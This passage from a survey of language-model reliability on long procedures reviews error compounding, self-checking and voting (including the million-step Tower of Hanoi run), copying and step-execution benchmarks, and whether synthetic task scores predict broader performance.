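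Sinha and colleagues measured how long a word-sum task leading models of 2025 could handle with a scratchpad. At 80 percent accuracy, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. The word counts somewhat overstate the number of steps that must be done in sequence, because a model can add numbers in any order and combine partial sums.

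Errors are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a conversation history with planted mistakes and found that models without a scratchpad made more mistakes of their own. Making the models larger did not fix this, but the reasoning models they tested were not affected. When one error leads to others, accuracy falls over the course of a task, so results on short tasks overestimate accuracy on long ones.

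Dependence between errors can also help, as with clustered bit errors, because a model whose errors all fall in a few runs completes more runs than it would if the same number of errors were independent.

Self-checking changes the calculation if the checks are good enough. Suppose the model makes an error in a share e of its steps, a check catches and repairs a share c of those errors, and it wrongly changes a share f of the correct steps. The error rate after checking is

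$$e(1-c)+(1-e)f$$

If a model gets 0.1 percent of steps wrong and a check corrects 90 percent of those errors with no false alarms, the error rate falls to 0.01 percent, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37 to 90 percent. If the check also makes one correct step in a thousand wrong, the chance drops to 33 percent, which is worse than not checking. A model checking its own work may also miss the errors it tends to make. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting models to verify their own answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from causing later ones.

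An outside program checks a model's work more reliably than the model does because it does not share the model's errors. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models could make moves, have the board checked for broken rules, and correct themselves. This raised success by 4.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, which already used a scratchpad, and by up to 30 points for models that did not.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting instead of checking. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using the fairly small model GPT-4.1 mini. Each call to the model handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the new positions. A program repeated each call, discarding answers that were too long or badly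 formatted, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It then passed the result to the next call.

If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, the right answer wins by a margin of k with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999, requiring a lead of three votes produces a wrong move about once in a billion steps, which gives a 99.9 percent chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without error. A lead of two would succeed only about a third of the time, and without voting the chance would be practically zero. The run contained no errors.

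This method also depends on errors being independent. If the model usually gave the same wrong answer at some position, voting would select that answer. One step in the run needed 18 rounds of votes, so some positions were harder than others. The result shows that the model could reliably make a single move when the prompt contained everything it needed. The program around it kept the sequence going and counted the votes, so the whole system carried out the million-step procedure, not the network alone.

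### Exact execution in 2026

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026), the prompt lists every step of an arithmetic procedure, such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and the model must report the last value. All 15 models tested were open, including gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Average accuracy fell from 63 percent with five steps to 20 percent with 95 steps.

A constant error rate per step cannot explain these two figures. At a constant rate, a score of 63 percent on five steps would mean about 91 percent accuracy per step, and only about one success in 7,000 at 95 steps. The average falls much more slowly because it combines strong and weak models with easy and hard arithmetic. Models scored about 35 points higher on procedures with only addition or only subtraction than on those with only multiplication or only division, where some results had nearly 200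 digits.

Panda and colleagues also checked the steps written by the ten models that usually showed their work. The share of steps before the first error fell from 89 percent on the shortest procedures to 28 percent on the longest. Many errors were small rounding differences. When the check tolerated differences of 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, one model's share rose from 52 to 85 percent. For seven models, 12 to 20 percent of all examples had a right final answer despite a wrong step, which can happen when later steps don't use the wrong value. A score based on final answers would count these as correct executions. On the longest procedures, 43 percent of the wrong answers were marked wrong because the model gave no answer in a readable format.

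*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) reported a similar decline when models ran a finite-state machine from a written list of rules. Larger models did better on short runs but became unreliable on long ones. Models struggled more with machines that had many rules to choose from at each step than with machines that had many states, which suggests that finding the right rule was a main difficulty.

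Wen and colleagues tested copying in closed models that were among the strongest in mid-2026. They asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made up of two different symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. All three models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50 percent on longer ones. The models also failed to copy lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists. These scores may not apply to the newer models that have appeared since July 2026.

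The strings were harder to copy than random ones because Wen and colleagues chose them to contain many repeats. In one experiment they repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some of them at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. This fits Jelassi and colleagues' finding that a small transformer made more mistakes when a run of five or more letters occurred twice.

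Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer whose position codes depend only on distance can copy every binary string of up to five bits. Two layers with rotary codes are enough for much longer strings. The large models have many more layers than that, so they probably fail because training doesn't find a solution that their design can represent. The distance between a symbol and its copy depends on the length of the string, but rotary codes make it easier to learn a fixed distance.

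### Do synthetic scores predict other performance?

The best evidence that synthetic scores carry over concerns network designs, not finished models. Poli and colleagues introduced mechanistic architecture design in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024). They trained small networks of many designs on six synthetic tasks and used the scores to choose which designs to scale up:

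- In-context recall: find the value stored earlier with a given key.
- Fuzzy recall: the same, with keys and values that span several tokens.
- Noisy recall: the same, with irrelevant tokens mixed in.
- Selective copying: copy some tokens in order and ignore the rest.
- Compression: pack the information in a sequence into a single vector.
- Memorization: learn fixed pairs during training and recall them later.

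They then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, to see how each design improved with more computation. Designs that scored better on the small tasks also tended to predict text better with the same amount of training computation. This makes sense because predicting text often requires recalling a name or a fact from earlier in the document or from training. But a model can do well on the memorization task by storing a lookup table, so a good average across the six tasks doesn't show that a design learns algorithms.

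A 2026 comparison by Wen and colleagues shows that a model design can do much better on a synthetic task without doing better on language tests. They built a transformer that gives each token two position numbers, a row and a column, and starts a new row at every line break, so a symbol and its copy on the next line have the same column however long the string is. Small one-layer networks of this type, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, perfectly copied strings 1,000 times as long. Wen and colleagues then used both this design and an ordinary transformer to train language models on web text, with 350 million to 1.4 billion weights. After further training on copying, the new design copied far better than the ordinary one, but the two did about equally well on tests of common-sense reasoning.

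Rankings of trained models also change from one test to another. Across the ten models in Pan and Williams's study, the rank correlation between bare ListOps and the story version is 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3, which dropped from fifth to last. Without it, the correlation is 0.88. The earlier latent tree models are a clearer example, because they did better than their rivals on language inference but worse on ListOps.

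Newer models do not always score higher on synthetic tasks. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) gave the same test to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.6, released in July 2026. Accuracy was 66 percent for the original GPT-5, 76 percent for GPT-5.2 and close to 86 percent for the others. The test switched off the scratchpad for GPT-5.1 and later models, so it did not measure their performance in ordinary use, where they can reason in writing before answering.

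Some failures carry over to more realistic tests. Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes also led to more mistakes when it carried out household tasks in a text game, shopped on a simulated website, or answered questions that required several tools. They still described improvement on their word-sum task as "necessary, but not sufficient" for long tasks in the real world. But it is not always necessary, because a model may be able to hand the sums to a program, although it still has to copy the right numbers into it.
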